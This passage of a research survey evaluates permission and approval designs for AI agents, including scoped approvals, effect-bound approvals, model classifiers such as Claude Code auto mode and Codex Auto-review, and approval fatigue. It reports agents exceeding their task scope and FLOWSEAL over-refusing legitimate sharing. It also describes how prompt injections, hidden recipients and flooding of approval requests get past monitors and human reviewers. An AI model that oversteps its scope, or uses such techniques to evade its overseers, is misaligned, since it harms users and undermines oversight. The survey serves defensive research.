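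### Reusing an earlier answer

Many products let the user click "Always allow" to stop further questions about a tool. The permission usually covers the whole tool, so a user who clicks it for a search of a sales folder also allows searches of every other folder the tool can reach.

ConLeash, which Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, introduced, limits a reused answer to calls that are no riskier than the one the user approved. It describes each call by four properties: where the input comes from, where the output goes, how sensitive the data is, and what the call does. Each property has an order from narrower to broader, so a single file is narrower than its folder. A new call runs without a prompt if it is no broader than an earlier approval on any of the four:

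| Property | Earlier approval | New call | Within the approval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Sales folder | Home folder | No |
| Output | Back to the agent | Back to the agent | Yes |
| Sensitivity | Ordinary | Ordinary | Yes |
| Effect | Read | Read | Yes |

One "no" triggers a new prompt, which offers the user a few wider limits to choose from. For the receipts, she could allow emails to the accountant's address with attachments from the receipts folder. A later attempt to send the accountant a salary file would need a new approval.

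Users can also write prohibitions in ordinary language, such as never sending files from outside the project folder to an outsider. A model translates the prohibition into a formal rule that no later approval overrides. ConLeash tracks sensitive data as it passes through other tools, so the rule still applies if the agent compresses a forbidden file before emailing it.

Li and colleagues tested the system with 16 people, each of whom used both ConLeash and ordinary tool-wide permissions. With ConLeash, participants chose a limited form of "Always allow" in 46.3% of decisions, compared with 13.3% for the tool-wide version. ConLeash allowed 41.9% of tool calls automatically because an earlier approval covered them. Fifteen participants preferred ConLeash and one had no preference. ConLeash correctly translated and enforced 45 of the 48 prohibitions that participants wrote, and the three failures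 involved vague prohibitions, such as "don't touch my photos".

These results show that people will use limited permissions when a prompt offers them. The study mainly measured which options participants chose and how many calls needed no prompt, so it does not show that people refuse harmful requests more often. A user who clicks through without reading may pick a broad limit just to end the questions. Before the study, 13 of the 16 participants said they used "Always allow" simply to dismiss prompts.

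A larger test used recordings of 50 real sessions from six developers. Li and colleagues counted 291 calls that went beyond what the user had previously allowed. ConLeash caught 278 of them, while tool-wide permission caught none. But the researchers labeled the calls using ConLeash's own definition of a boundary, so the test shows how reliably ConLeash applies that definition, not how many of the calls were dangerous. ConLeash also relies on a language model, which can misread a call, to identify the four properties before ordinary code compares them with the earlier approvals.

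Users also need a way to withdraw lasting permissions. Michael and Roesner surveyed 21 proposals and found only six that clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later. In Claude Cowork, new sessions started without earlier permissions, but a user who reopened an old session could not withdraw its existing folder access.

### Tying an approval to an exact action

Fewer prompts do not help if the remaining ones are misleading. An agent under an attacker's control may describe an email accurately but omit that a copy goes to the attacker. It may also get approval for one action and then carry out another.

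*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) argues that an approval protects the user only if a compromised agent cannot produce it and it applies to exactly the action that runs. European payment rules similarly require that the code a customer enters in online banking be valid only for the amount and payee on the screen.

Many tools for building agents fall short of this. Kodathala and colleagues examined ten. In four of the eight where they could test the link between approval and action, someone could change the action after the user had approved it. None of the seven they could test for flooding limited how many approval requests an agent could make in a run.

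Their own design, Agent Step-Up (ASU), puts a gateway on a separate computer between the agent and its tools. An approval works as follows:

1. The agent submits a tool call. The gateway converts it into a standard description of the effect and computes a digest, a short code that changes if any detail changes.
2. The gateway builds the approval prompt from that description and displays it on the user's phone. The prompt lists every recipient, makes invisible characters visible, and puts any explanation from the agent in a box marked as untrusted.
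3. If the user approves, the phone signs a message that includes the digest.
4. The gateway runs the call it stored at the first step, once. If the agent resubmits the call with different details, the gateway refuses it.

The second step is trusted display, because the agent cannot write or alter the main text. The third and fourth steps are effect binding, which ties the approval to one action.

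In simulation, ASU's binding stopped every attack that swapped a call's details after approval or used the same approval twice. These attacks always succeeded when an approval covered a whole run or session. This protection does not depend on how carefully the user reads, because the gateway compares the details itself.

The benefit of trusted display is less certain because it depends on the reader. Kodathala and colleagues replayed 609 combinations of AgentDojo tasks and injections in which the agent lied about what it was doing. When the prompt contained only the agent's description, 54% of the attacks succeeded. With the trusted prompt, 3% did, all through actions that the policy allowed without asking for approval. But the approver was a program that compared the prompt with the action the task called for, which the researchers describe as an upper limit and better than any person. A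 second program believed the agent's explanation whenever the prompt showed one. With that approver, 54% of attacks still succeeded with the trusted prompt. Removing the explanation reduced this to 5%.

The researchers then used 15 language models as approvers, because some products already let a model approve actions. The models judged 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests:

| What the model saw | Attacks refused | Harmless requests refused |
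|---|---|---|
| The agent's description | 30% | 0% |
| The trusted prompt | 98% | 16% |

For example, all 15 models approved the email with the hidden copy when they saw only the agent's description, but all refused it when the prompt listed both recipients.

Most of the false refusals came from the test materials, in which the researchers had replaced the text of messages with placeholders. The placeholder was the stated reason for 88 of the 103 refusals of harmless requests, and without those the false refusal rate would be about 2%. The placeholders do not explain the gain in refused attacks, because the models would have caught 92% of attacks even if every refusal that mentioned a placeholder counted as a miss.

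No people took part in any of these tests, so they don't measure how often a person would notice the extra recipient. The results on fatigue also come from simulated users. Kodathala and colleagues assumed that each prompt in a session makes the simulated user more likely to approve the next one. Under their central assumptions, 35% of attacks succeeded when the system asked about everything, 31% when it asked only about amounts and new payees, and 62% when it asked about nothing. The ranking of these policies changed when the researchers varied how quickly the user tires. Without measurements from real users, designers cannot use the simulation to decide how often to ask.

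ASU also did not solve flooding. When ASU limited the number of requests, an agent that kept asking still got approval in 45% to 60% of simulated trials, down from 100% without limits.

ASU lets the user tick "allow similar" to reuse an approval for later actions, with fixed recipients and a cap on amounts. In a simulation of an attack that tried to extend an approval to a new recipient, this option reduced the success rate from 20% to zero for a fairly attentive simulated user, but raised it from 30% to 70% for a careless one, because one careless click also approved later actions.

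Using a phone added no measurable protection over showing the same trusted prompt on the agent's own computer. But the attacker in the tests could not tamper with that computer's screen, and the risk of such tampering is the main reason to use a separate device.

### Showing where the data came from

A trusted prompt would show the new accountant's address exactly, but not where the agent found it. An agent that tracks labels has that information already, and could include it in the prompt. For the email with the receipts, the prompt could contain:

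| Information for the user | Where the system gets it |
|---|---|
| The full address of the recipient | The argument of the tool call |
| The address came from an email, not from you | The source tag on the address |
| The attachment came from your receipts folder | The source tag on the attachment |
| Only you can read these receipts at present | The reader tag on the attachment |
| Approval would give this address access | The policy check that failed |

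The trusted part of the system would have to write these lines, because a hijacked agent could leave out the source of the address.

Such a display would also repeat the labels' errors. The company-wide update, for example, inherited a personnel record's label but doesn't contain personnel data, so it would be false to tell the user that it does. An accurate prompt would be "The agent read a personnel record before writing this," but users may learn to ignore such warnings if nearly every message has one.

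Nobody has yet tested this kind of prompt with users of a label-tracking agent such as FIDES or FLOWSH. The closest experiment is in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, November 2026). In its main example, a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. An injection makes the agent copy the raw invoices into `report.csv`, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are permitted, so the request looks fine unless the user knows what went into the file.

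The system records which files the agent used to make each new file. As with labels, a new file inherits the sources of everything that went into it. The prompt shows the user's original restriction, the exact action and the relevant history. It then shows that the attachment contains data from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor, without indicating whether this breaks the restriction.

Eighty volunteers each used one of four versions of the prompt and made 12 decisions, half of them about harmful requests:

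| Prompt | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, linked into a stated result | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Participants approved fewer than half as many harmful requests with the fullest prompt as with the shortest, and refused only slightly more legitimate ones. Most of the improvement came from giving them more information. The benefit of linking the facts is uncertain. The adjusted difference between the last two prompts was 7.9 points in favour of linking, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. When the harm depended on a chain of steps, participants approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with each of these two prompts.

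The experiment also can't isolate the value of showing where data came from, because the third prompt added both the user's restriction and the history of the files. A reminder of the restriction might have helped by itself. Separating the two effects would require testing a prompt that shows the restriction without the history.

The statements on the screen were always correct, which would not be true in practice. In a separate test of 120 harmful actions, the monitoring system identified 107, missed 7 and marked the other 6 as having too little evidence to judge. Hossain and colleagues note that a confident but wrong summary could mislead users, and that nobody has tested whether users would notice the error.

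The fullest prompt took about 17 seconds longer than the short description and stopped another 31% of the harmful requests. But half of the requests were harmful, so participants had good reason to read. In ordinary use, the extra time might not seem worthwhile. If 1 request in 1,000 were harmful and people read just as carefully, the longer prompt would be worth using only if the average harm were worse than losing about 15 hours of work. That would justify it for a payment or a confidential file, but not for every command in a coding session.

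Even with a perfect display of the labels, the user could not tell from them whether the new accountant's address is genuine. She would know that it came from an email, but would have to check it some other way, for example by phoning the accountant on a number she already has.

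## Letting a model approve in the user's place

Even a clear prompt works only if the user reads it. Two widely used coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, can now send most risky actions to a second model for approval and ask the user only occasionally.

### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers of actions. File reads, file searches and actions the user has narrowly permitted in advance run without a check. Edits inside the project folder also run unchecked, since the user can review them later through version control. A classifier checks everything else, including shell commands and web requests. Auto mode suspends very broad permissions, such as one that allows any Python command, because they would let the riskiest commands skip the classifier.

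The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, leaning towards blocking. If it flags an action, it checks it again with step-by-step reasoning. It applies more than twenty default rules against actions such as destroying data, weakening security, running outside code and bypassing review on shared systems. It then checks for exceptions and for evidence that the user authorised the action. For example, a request to clean up some branches does not authorise deleting a batch of them.

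The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or tool results. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence the classifier, and text planted in a web page can't reach it directly. A separate probe scans tool results for planted instructions and warns the agent about them.

Withholding tool results from the classifier also hides where data came from. If an agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the job's name came from a database or the agent made it up. It also couldn't tell where the new accountant's address came from. A source label could provide this information without exposing the classifier to the text of a stranger's email.

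When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval. If no user is present, it ends the run.

Anthropic has since added "hard denies" for actions such as sending code or secrets to an outside service. The user can't authorise these actions within auto mode and has to switch modes or run the command themselves. The classifier still has to recognise these actions, so a hard deny is less certain than a rule that ordinary software enforces.

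Anthropic launched auto mode as an option in March 2026 and made it the default for new sessions on individual and team plans from August 14. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode by November 12, with exceptions such as a configuration for US health-privacy rules.

### Codex's Auto-review

Codex runs in a sandbox and uses a model to review only the actions that the sandbox doesn't already allow. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them without review. A separate reviewer agent approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. Codex found a safer alternative for four of the denied actions and stopped to ask the user about the other three, whereas manual approval would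 have interrupted the user 720 times.

Unlike Anthropic's classifier, the reviewer described in OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation gets relevant tool results and the agent's visible messages, and it can look up missing facts. This gives it more context but also exposes it to planted text. Codex ends the current turn after three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. The user can override a denial for one exact action, but the reviewer may still refuse it. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* adds that the reviewer can approve even high-risk actions if the user has authorised them clearly enough.

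In OpenAI's own tests on synthetic cases, the reviewer caught 90.3% of actions in which the agent exceeded its task. It also caught 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. When injections that deleted or altered data were included, the second figure fell to 90.2%. Trębacz and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to cases not serious enough to block. They also report that attackers in their tests sometimes misled the reviewer, and they warn against treating the reviewer as a guarantee.

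### Anthropic's evidence

Anthropic's first published tests used 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real cases in which Claude had exceeded its task, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data:

| | Harmless calls blocked | Overreach missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick first stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all of the needless blocks but lets through more of the dangerous actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

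Anthropic later compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. Its safety pipeline had flagged all the sessions for review, and the accounts had opted in to such analysis. A model graded how much harm the agent did and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, on the scale of deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

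These figures don't show that auto mode prevented the harm. Users were not assigned a mode at random, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the pipeline flagged 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 10,000 auto-mode sessions, serious harm would be slightly more common in auto mode, at 7.2 sessions per 10,000 compared with 6.3 in manual mode. Anthropic does not report how often it flagged sessions in each mode.

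Anthropic also ran a two-week pilot with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, which inserted synthetic attacks into recordings of real coding sessions. Apollo shared some successful attacks, Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and Apollo tested it again on attacks Anthropic had never had access to. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On the unseen attacks, the new classifier caught about half of those the old one had missed and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. That would reduce a 12% miss rate to just under 8%, so most of the improvement seems to carry over to new attacks. Anthropic does not say who paid for the pilot.

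Anthropic commissioned the third test from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review.

The result is much better evidence about the Claude models than about auto mode. With no permission checks, attacks on the Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time, so the classifier had almost no successful attacks left to stop. Auto-review made a larger measurable difference, since attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time without it. The test left out the safeguards in both companies' own browser tools, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results. Repeating one scenario ten times also gives less information than testing ten different scenarios. If 4% of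 similar scenarios could defeat auto mode, a sample of 72 would include none of them about one time in 20.

### Independent tests

Outside researchers have found much higher miss rates, mostly on tasks where the user's request is ambiguous. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 operations tasks, such as cancelling jobs or deleting old files, without fully specifying which targets the agent could touch. Of the actions that went beyond the permitted targets, 81.0% got through. One reason was that 36.8% of the actions that changed something were edits inside the project folder, which auto mode doesn't check. The classifier also missed 70.3% of the dangerous actions that reached it and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. Ji and colleagues stress that their tasks differ from ordinary use, so these figures do not contradict Anthropic's 17%.

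For *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same tasks in November on newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's coding agent, Qwen Code. Claude Code's checker approved 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions (54%), Codex's approved 78 of 84 (93%), and Qwen Code's approved 28 of 35 (80%). None of the three checkers blocked out-of-scope actions significantly more often than authorised ones.

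However, 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that appeared in neither the user's request nor anything the agent had read. For example, one user asked the agent to delete old files in a range of tickets without saying whose files it could delete, and the benchmark allowed only the user's own. A careful human reviewer with the same information could also have approved the wrong deletion, although the user would presumably have known not to.

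Yang and colleagues then added a sentence stating the permitted scope to each request, and had the checkers judge the same actions again. The miss rates here cover the 132 actions or, for Codex's second figure, two separate runs:

| Checker | Misses, original request | Misses, scope stated | Authorised actions blocked, original request | Authorised actions blocked, scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
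| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Using a stronger model did not make up for the missing sentence. Codex's checker missed 77 of the 84 actions with its usual model and 82 with a stronger one. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1 with Claude Opus 5.5, but only because that model refused to answer whenever the checker asked it to reason about an action, and Claude Code blocks the action when the model refuses.

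When the agents repeated the whole tasks with the scope stated, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. This is a good reason to ask users to state limits at the start. But the sentences stating the scope contained the same rules that the benchmark used to score the actions, and real users may not think of every rule in advance. A limit such as "only files in the development environment that belong to Alex" is also precise enough for ordinary software to enforce, if it can look up who owns each file.

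### An average miss rate and a determined attacker

Willison's objection that 99% is a failing grade in security applies to these classifiers too. He notes that a defense against ordinary database attacks would be disastrous if it failed 1% of the time. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and a 95% chance in 300. Real attackers can do better, because they can test attacks on their own copy of the product and use only the ones that work.

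One outside test supports the objection. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) recounts security researcher Johann Rehberger's report of an attack that worked against auto mode 80% of the time. The attack misled the agent about its environment rather than relying on it to obey planted instructions, so Trajectory's prompt-injection test did not measure this weakness. An attack that works this often matters more to a victim than a low average success rate across attacks that nobody uses. In a few runs, the agent noticed the harmful program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the attempt.

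Anthropic argues from its experiment with paid testers that the realistic alternative to auto mode is a user who approves nearly everything. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but he points out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands in that experiment. He also wants independent confirmation of the prompt-injection results.

Anthropic's comparison is the right one for accidents. An agent that deletes the wrong branch because it misread a request is not searching for the classifier's weak points, so an average miss rate is a fair guide to the remaining risk if the test resembles real use. For attacks, the comparison shows that a tired user is also a poor defence, but not that a model is good enough to be the only defence.

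It also does not address Willison's reason for preferring a sandbox. When auto mode launched, Willison (2026) wrote in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that he wanted fixed limits on files and network connections because a model's decisions are not deterministic. Yang and colleagues' results support this, as Claude Code's checker made 13, 10 and 16 errors in three rounds of testing on the same 24 out-of-scope actions and the original requests. A sandbox treats the same action the same way every time, though its rules are cruder. Codex uses both a sandbox and a model reviewer, and OpenAI advises users to fix the sandbox's limits before relying on the reviewer to approve a stream of routine requests.

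A model can also make the remaining human decisions more worthwhile. Suppose 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, and a classifier catches 89% of the dangerous ones and flags 0.4% of the rest. It will flag about five actions per 1,000, and about 18% of those will be dangerous. If the user reviews only flagged actions, a 15-second review is worthwhile when a dangerous action would destroy more than about a minute and a half of work. Without the classifier, the threshold would be over four hours. This is only an illustration, because the classifier's rates come from different tests and Claude Code normally returns a blocked action to the agent first. The user also never gets a chance to stop the 11% of dangerous actions that the classifier misses.

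Anthropic says that auto mode does not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. A user who actually reads every command may lose protection by switching to auto mode.

### Predicting what the user would share

Classifiers for coding agents mostly check whether an action is dangerous. Whether to share personal data can depend on the user's preferences, which a model might learn from earlier choices. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 205 people train an imaginary assistant by deciding whether it could share items such as a travel itinerary or a bank account number with various tools always, never, or only this time. The researchers' model then predicted choices it had not seen, using each person's history and the choices of people with similar preferences.

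The model was right 85.1% of the time. It granted access in 15.2% of cases where the person had refused and denied it in 14.8% of cases where the person had agreed. People had agreed to 5,244 of the 7,563 requests in the data, so approving every request would have been right 69.3% of the time. With no history for a person, the researchers' model was right only 66.9% of the time. A history of one to four tasks raised this to 77.7%.

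Asking the user about uncertain cases makes the predictions safer but saves fewer prompts. When Wu and colleagues kept only the model's most confident predictions, accuracy rose to 94.4%, but these covered just 25.9% of requests, so the user would still have to answer the rest. Accuracy was lowest for some of the most sensitive data. It was 59.1% for payment details, where the model usually refused access that people had granted.

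The test also left out some of the hardest decisions, because it used only "always" and "never" answers and excluded every case in which the person wanted the assistant to ask again. A model that predicts what a user will approve also reproduces her mistakes. When participants wrongly believed that a task needed the data the assistant requested, they shared it 78.2% of the time.

### A model that releases labelled data

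*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* introduced FLOWSEAL in September 2026, which puts a model inside a label-tracking system. Ordinary software intercepts every message that leaves the system. If the recipient is neither approved nor banned, a separate model compares the message with the private records and returns "safe" or "blocked". This model receives nothing else from the conversation, so an outsider can't argue with it directly.

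Across eight kinds of attack, the system leaked between 0% and 3.3% of the sensitive items. It completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best of the prompt-based defences in the test. Replacing the model's verdict with a fixed answer shows how much depends on it. These results are for one kind of attack:

| Final check on unknown recipients | Sensitive items leaked | Harmless tasks completed |
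|---|---|---|
| Model decides | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| Always blocks | 1.3% | 0% |
| Always releases | 24.9% | 79.4% |

Labels alone would have stopped the agent from answering anyone, because every recipient was unknown and the simulated data owner ignored requests for permission. The model makes the system usable by deciding which messages contain nothing private. Its main weakness is that it can miss a private fact that has been paraphrased. The attacks in the test mostly aimed to confuse the agent, so the low leak rates do not show how the final check would perform against an attacker looking for its errors.

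FLOWSEAL was also too cautious when it should have shared information. In a test where the owner would agree if asked, it delivered the requested information 32.7% of the time, compared with 61% to 86% for the other defences. Its agent asked the owner for consent less often.

### What remains of the guarantee

FLOWSEAL includes a proof that no message derived from a private record can reach an unauthorised recipient unless the model wrongly declares it safe. The proof covers the software around the model. A hijacked agent can't skip the check or remove a label, so an attacker has to get the model to make one narrow decision wrongly. The proof does not limit how often that happens. The 0% to 3.3% comes from testing and applies only to attacks like those tested. The proof also implies that nothing leaks when the check always blocks, so the 1.3% in the table must come from scoring errors or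 from something the proof's assumptions leave out.

CaMeL and FIDES already let a user approve flows that the labels forbid, so replacing the user with a model changes who makes the exceptions but not the form of the guarantee. A model does not tire after 50 prompts, but many users rely on the same model, so an attacker who finds an error can use it against all of them. The model's verdict can also become a side channel. It depends on the private records, so an outsider who notices whether a message arrives may learn up to one bit about them.

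A designer can keep part of the guarantee unconditional by limiting what the model may release. If ordinary software refuses to send anything labelled as a password to an outsider, even when the model approves it, a mistake by the model can't release the password through a labelled flow. However, this rule also blocks any message that has merely inherited the password's label.

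## How stricter tracking and user approval affect each other

Strict tracking closes leaks that looser systems miss, and approval prompts let legitimate work continue when a check fails. Together they may protect the user less than expected, because stricter tracking can produce more prompts and people read prompts less carefully the more they see. The argument runs:

1. To close implicit flows, a system has to label more actions as dependent on private or untrusted data.
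2. Useful tasks often depend on such data.
3. So more legitimate actions fail the policy check.
4. The system passes failed checks to the user.
5. Users catch a smaller share of dangerous requests as prompts accumulate.
6. So beyond some point, stricter tracking stops fewer dangerous flows.

The last step needs more support than the other five, because stricter tracking also brings more of the dangerous flows to the user's attention. This gain may outweigh the harm from users reviewing requests less carefully. Whether it does depends on how many more dangerous flows users see and how much less carefully they review each request.

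### An illustration

Suppose a lax tracker flags 60 of every 100 dangerous flows and a strict one flags all 100. These two figures are assumptions. The catch rates come from Anthropic's paid testers, who refused about 17% of dangerous coding commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Assume that the lax tracker's user is still fresh and that the strict tracker's user has already seen 50 prompts, except in the last row, where the user sees only the lax tracker's prompts:

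| Design | Dangerous flows flagged | Dangerous flows stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Lax tracker, asks the user | 60 | 60 × 17% = 10.2 |
| Strict tracker, asks the user | 100 | 100 × 5% = 5 |
| Lax tracker, refuses | 60 | 60 |
| Strict tracker, refuses | 100 | 100 |
| Strict tracker, asks about the lax tracker's 60 and refuses the other 40 | 100 | 10.2 + 40 = 50.2 |

If both systems ask users for approval, the strict one stops about half as many dangerous flows as the lax one. To stop more of them than the lax system does, the strict system's users would have to catch more than 60% × 17% = 10.2% of them.

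If the 60 flows that both trackers flag are explicit, the strict tracker's user stops only 3 of them instead of 10.2, but also stops 2 of the 40 implicit ones. This is usually worse overall, because an explicit flow can carry a whole document, while an implicit one often carries a single bit.

But the comparison is unfair to strict tracking, because its users also start each session fresh. Suppose they catch 17% for the first 50 prompts and 5% after that, and a dangerous flow is equally likely at any prompt. Over a session of *N* prompts, where *N* is at least 50, their average catch rate is

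(50 × 17% + (*N* − 50) × 5%) / *N* = 5% + 600% / *N*

This stays above 10.2% until the session passes 115 prompts, which would take about 96 office tasks at the 1.2 approvals per completed task that Kim and colleagues measured for FLOWSH.

A slower decline also changes the result. In the phone-app experiment by Vance and colleagues, people who always saw the same warning refused 87% of risky apps at first and 55% three weeks later. At those rates, the lax tracker would stop 60% × 87% = 52.2 flows and the strict one 55. Strict tracking could reach the point where it does harm, but the published catch rates do not show that it has.

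### Whether more labels mean more prompts

For a fixed plan, stricter labels can only add failures, because a policy that rejects one label also rejects every more restrictive label.

It is unclear how many failures this adds. The tests of CaMeL and SPA enabled several rules at once, so they do not show how many refusals came from control flow alone. The number also depends on the policy. FLOWSH's rule allows a request based only on trusted data, even if some of that data is secret. A user who asks her agent to book a train only if she can afford it would see no prompt, because no untrusted data influenced the booking, but the railway could still infer something about her balance.

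The best objection to the third step is that the plan can change. A planner that is given the rules can look for a plan that satisfies them. Kolluri and colleagues found that PRUDENTIA, which plans this way, cut interventions by a factor of up to 2.5 on data-dependent tasks. A planner given the strict tracking rules could send "See you on Saturday" before it looked up the user's balance, if the user's request allowed that order.

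However, PRUDENTIA uses FIDES's tracking, which does not account for secrets that influence control flow. Its reduction in prompts is therefore little evidence of how many extra prompts strict tracking would cause. Planning also cannot remove a dependence that the user asked for, such as the condition on the train booking. Kolluri and colleagues add that a planner cannot know the labels of tool results in advance, and that even an all-knowing planner would typically need a person's help with some tasks.

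### Refusing instead of asking

A designer doesn't have to pass failed checks to the user. In the illustration, a system that refuses every flagged flow gets safer as its tracking gets stricter, so the harm in the original argument comes from asking the user to approve flagged flows.

Designers ask the user for approval because refusing would block tasks the user wants done. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) proposes a quick confirmation instead of a refusal when an untrusted value affects a change in the user's own environment, such as moving a file to a shared folder. Garby and colleagues report that TypeGuard's developers also suggested asking the user, after finding that many AgentDojo tasks "involve flows that no secure policy would admit".

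The cost varies a great deal between systems. Policy checks nearly halved the share of banking tasks that CaMeL completed, and FLOWSH completed a third fewer office runs without an approver. Hossain and colleagues got a much better result from the monitor behind their approval interface. They ran two small open models with the monitor on and off, and let it block actions without asking anyone:

| | Unsafe actions carried out, monitor off | Unsafe actions carried out, monitor on | Legitimate runs completed, monitor off | Legitimate runs completed, monitor on |
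|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52 of 120 | 6 of 120 | 104 of 120 | 100 of 120 |
| Qwen3 8B | 58 of 120 | 7 of 120 | 110 of 120 | 106 of 120 |

The monitor blocked few harmless actions here because it checked each action against a restriction the user had stated for that task, such as sending an auditor only summary totals. General rules about secret and untrusted data catch many more harmless actions. The monitor also needs complete records. When some were missing and it blocked every action it could not assess, completion of legitimate tasks fell to 76.7%.

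Hossain and colleagues suggest sending only those uncertain cases to the user, with a note of what evidence is missing. This would limit the number of prompts, but the monitor traces how files derive from one another and doesn't record which branch of a plan ran. The number of prompts may therefore not stay low in a system that also refuses implicit flows.

### Whether clearer prompts would help

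In Hossain and colleagues' user study, the most complete prompt cut the approval rate for harmful requests from 55.0% to 24.2%. This is the best evidence against the fifth step. If users caught three-quarters of dangerous flows no matter how many prompts they saw, strict tracking would clearly be worthwhile.

The comparison between trackers depends on both how high the catch rate starts and how fast it falls. If a clearer prompt tripled both of the testers' rates, to 51% and 15%, the lax tracker would stop 30.6 dangerous flows and the strict one 15. Both users would be better protected, but the strict tracker would still stop only about half as many flows. Clearer prompts could help strict tracking catch up only if they also slowed the decline. The study could not show whether they do, because each person made only 12 decisions, half of them about harmful requests.

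Some users turn permission prompts off instead of reading them. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have at some point bypassed permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written their own rule to allow some of these commands, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. If a strict tracker led users to turn off its prompts, those prompts would no longer prevent any dangerous actions, however well they explained the danger.

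### A model of limited attention

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models how the number of approval requests affects safety. Turan labelled 83 of 125 coding-agent actions as needing approval or outright blocking. A program gave each action a risk score and sent actions that scored above a threshold to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer made no mistakes up to a certain number of reviews, then became two percentage points less reliable with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%.

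| Reviews before attention declines | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed when the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Dangerous actions go through unseen if too few actions are sent for review, but sending too many wears out the reviewer. Turan says this result follows from the fatigue curve he assumed and needs a study with real people. He also assumed a reviewer who starts out very good at catching dangerous actions, whereas Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands from the start.

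Turan's model does not represent label tracking. Raising its threshold exempts the actions with the lowest risk scores from user approval first, whereas a lax tracker ignores implicit flows regardless of how dangerous they are.

An attacker could also exploit the reviewer's limits by triggering many harmless approval requests before a dangerous one. When the reviewer had a capacity of 25 reviews, a system that escalated 88% of routine actions let the attacker's action through 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. A system that escalated 26% resisted the attack until about 100 harmless actions. Strict tracking could make this attack easier, because one untrusted message can taint many later actions.

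No study has yet tested strict tracking with real users. Hossain and colleagues come closest, but they tested their monitor without users, and the statements they showed participants were always correct. A direct test would give two groups of users the same tasks and hidden attacks, one group with strict tracking and the other with lax tracking, and run long enough for approval prompts to accumulate.

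### When an approval opens a leak

Even a user who reads every prompt carefully can lose data through the approval mechanism. In two examples from Dongol, an agent reads an email from an outsider, a user named Alice approves a reply, and the agent sends it. The agent's memory also holds private data that the plan never sends.

In the first example, Tool Approval, Alice's approval permits the next use of the email tool, whatever the message contains. The outsider's email includes an instruction to send the private data. Alice rightly approves the text of her reply, but the model follows the instruction before the plan sends that reply. The monitor applies her unused approval to the injected message and lets it out. That uses up the approval, so the monitor then blocks Alice's reply.

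The second example, Call Approval, uses a form of effect binding, so the approval covers only the exact reply Alice saw. An injected message can now go out only if it is identical to that reply. This creates two cases:

| Private data | Injected message | Planned reply | What the outsider receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differs from Alice's reply | Blocked | Sent | Alice's reply at the planned step |
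| Matches Alice's reply | Sent | Blocked, because the approval is used up | The same text one step earlier |

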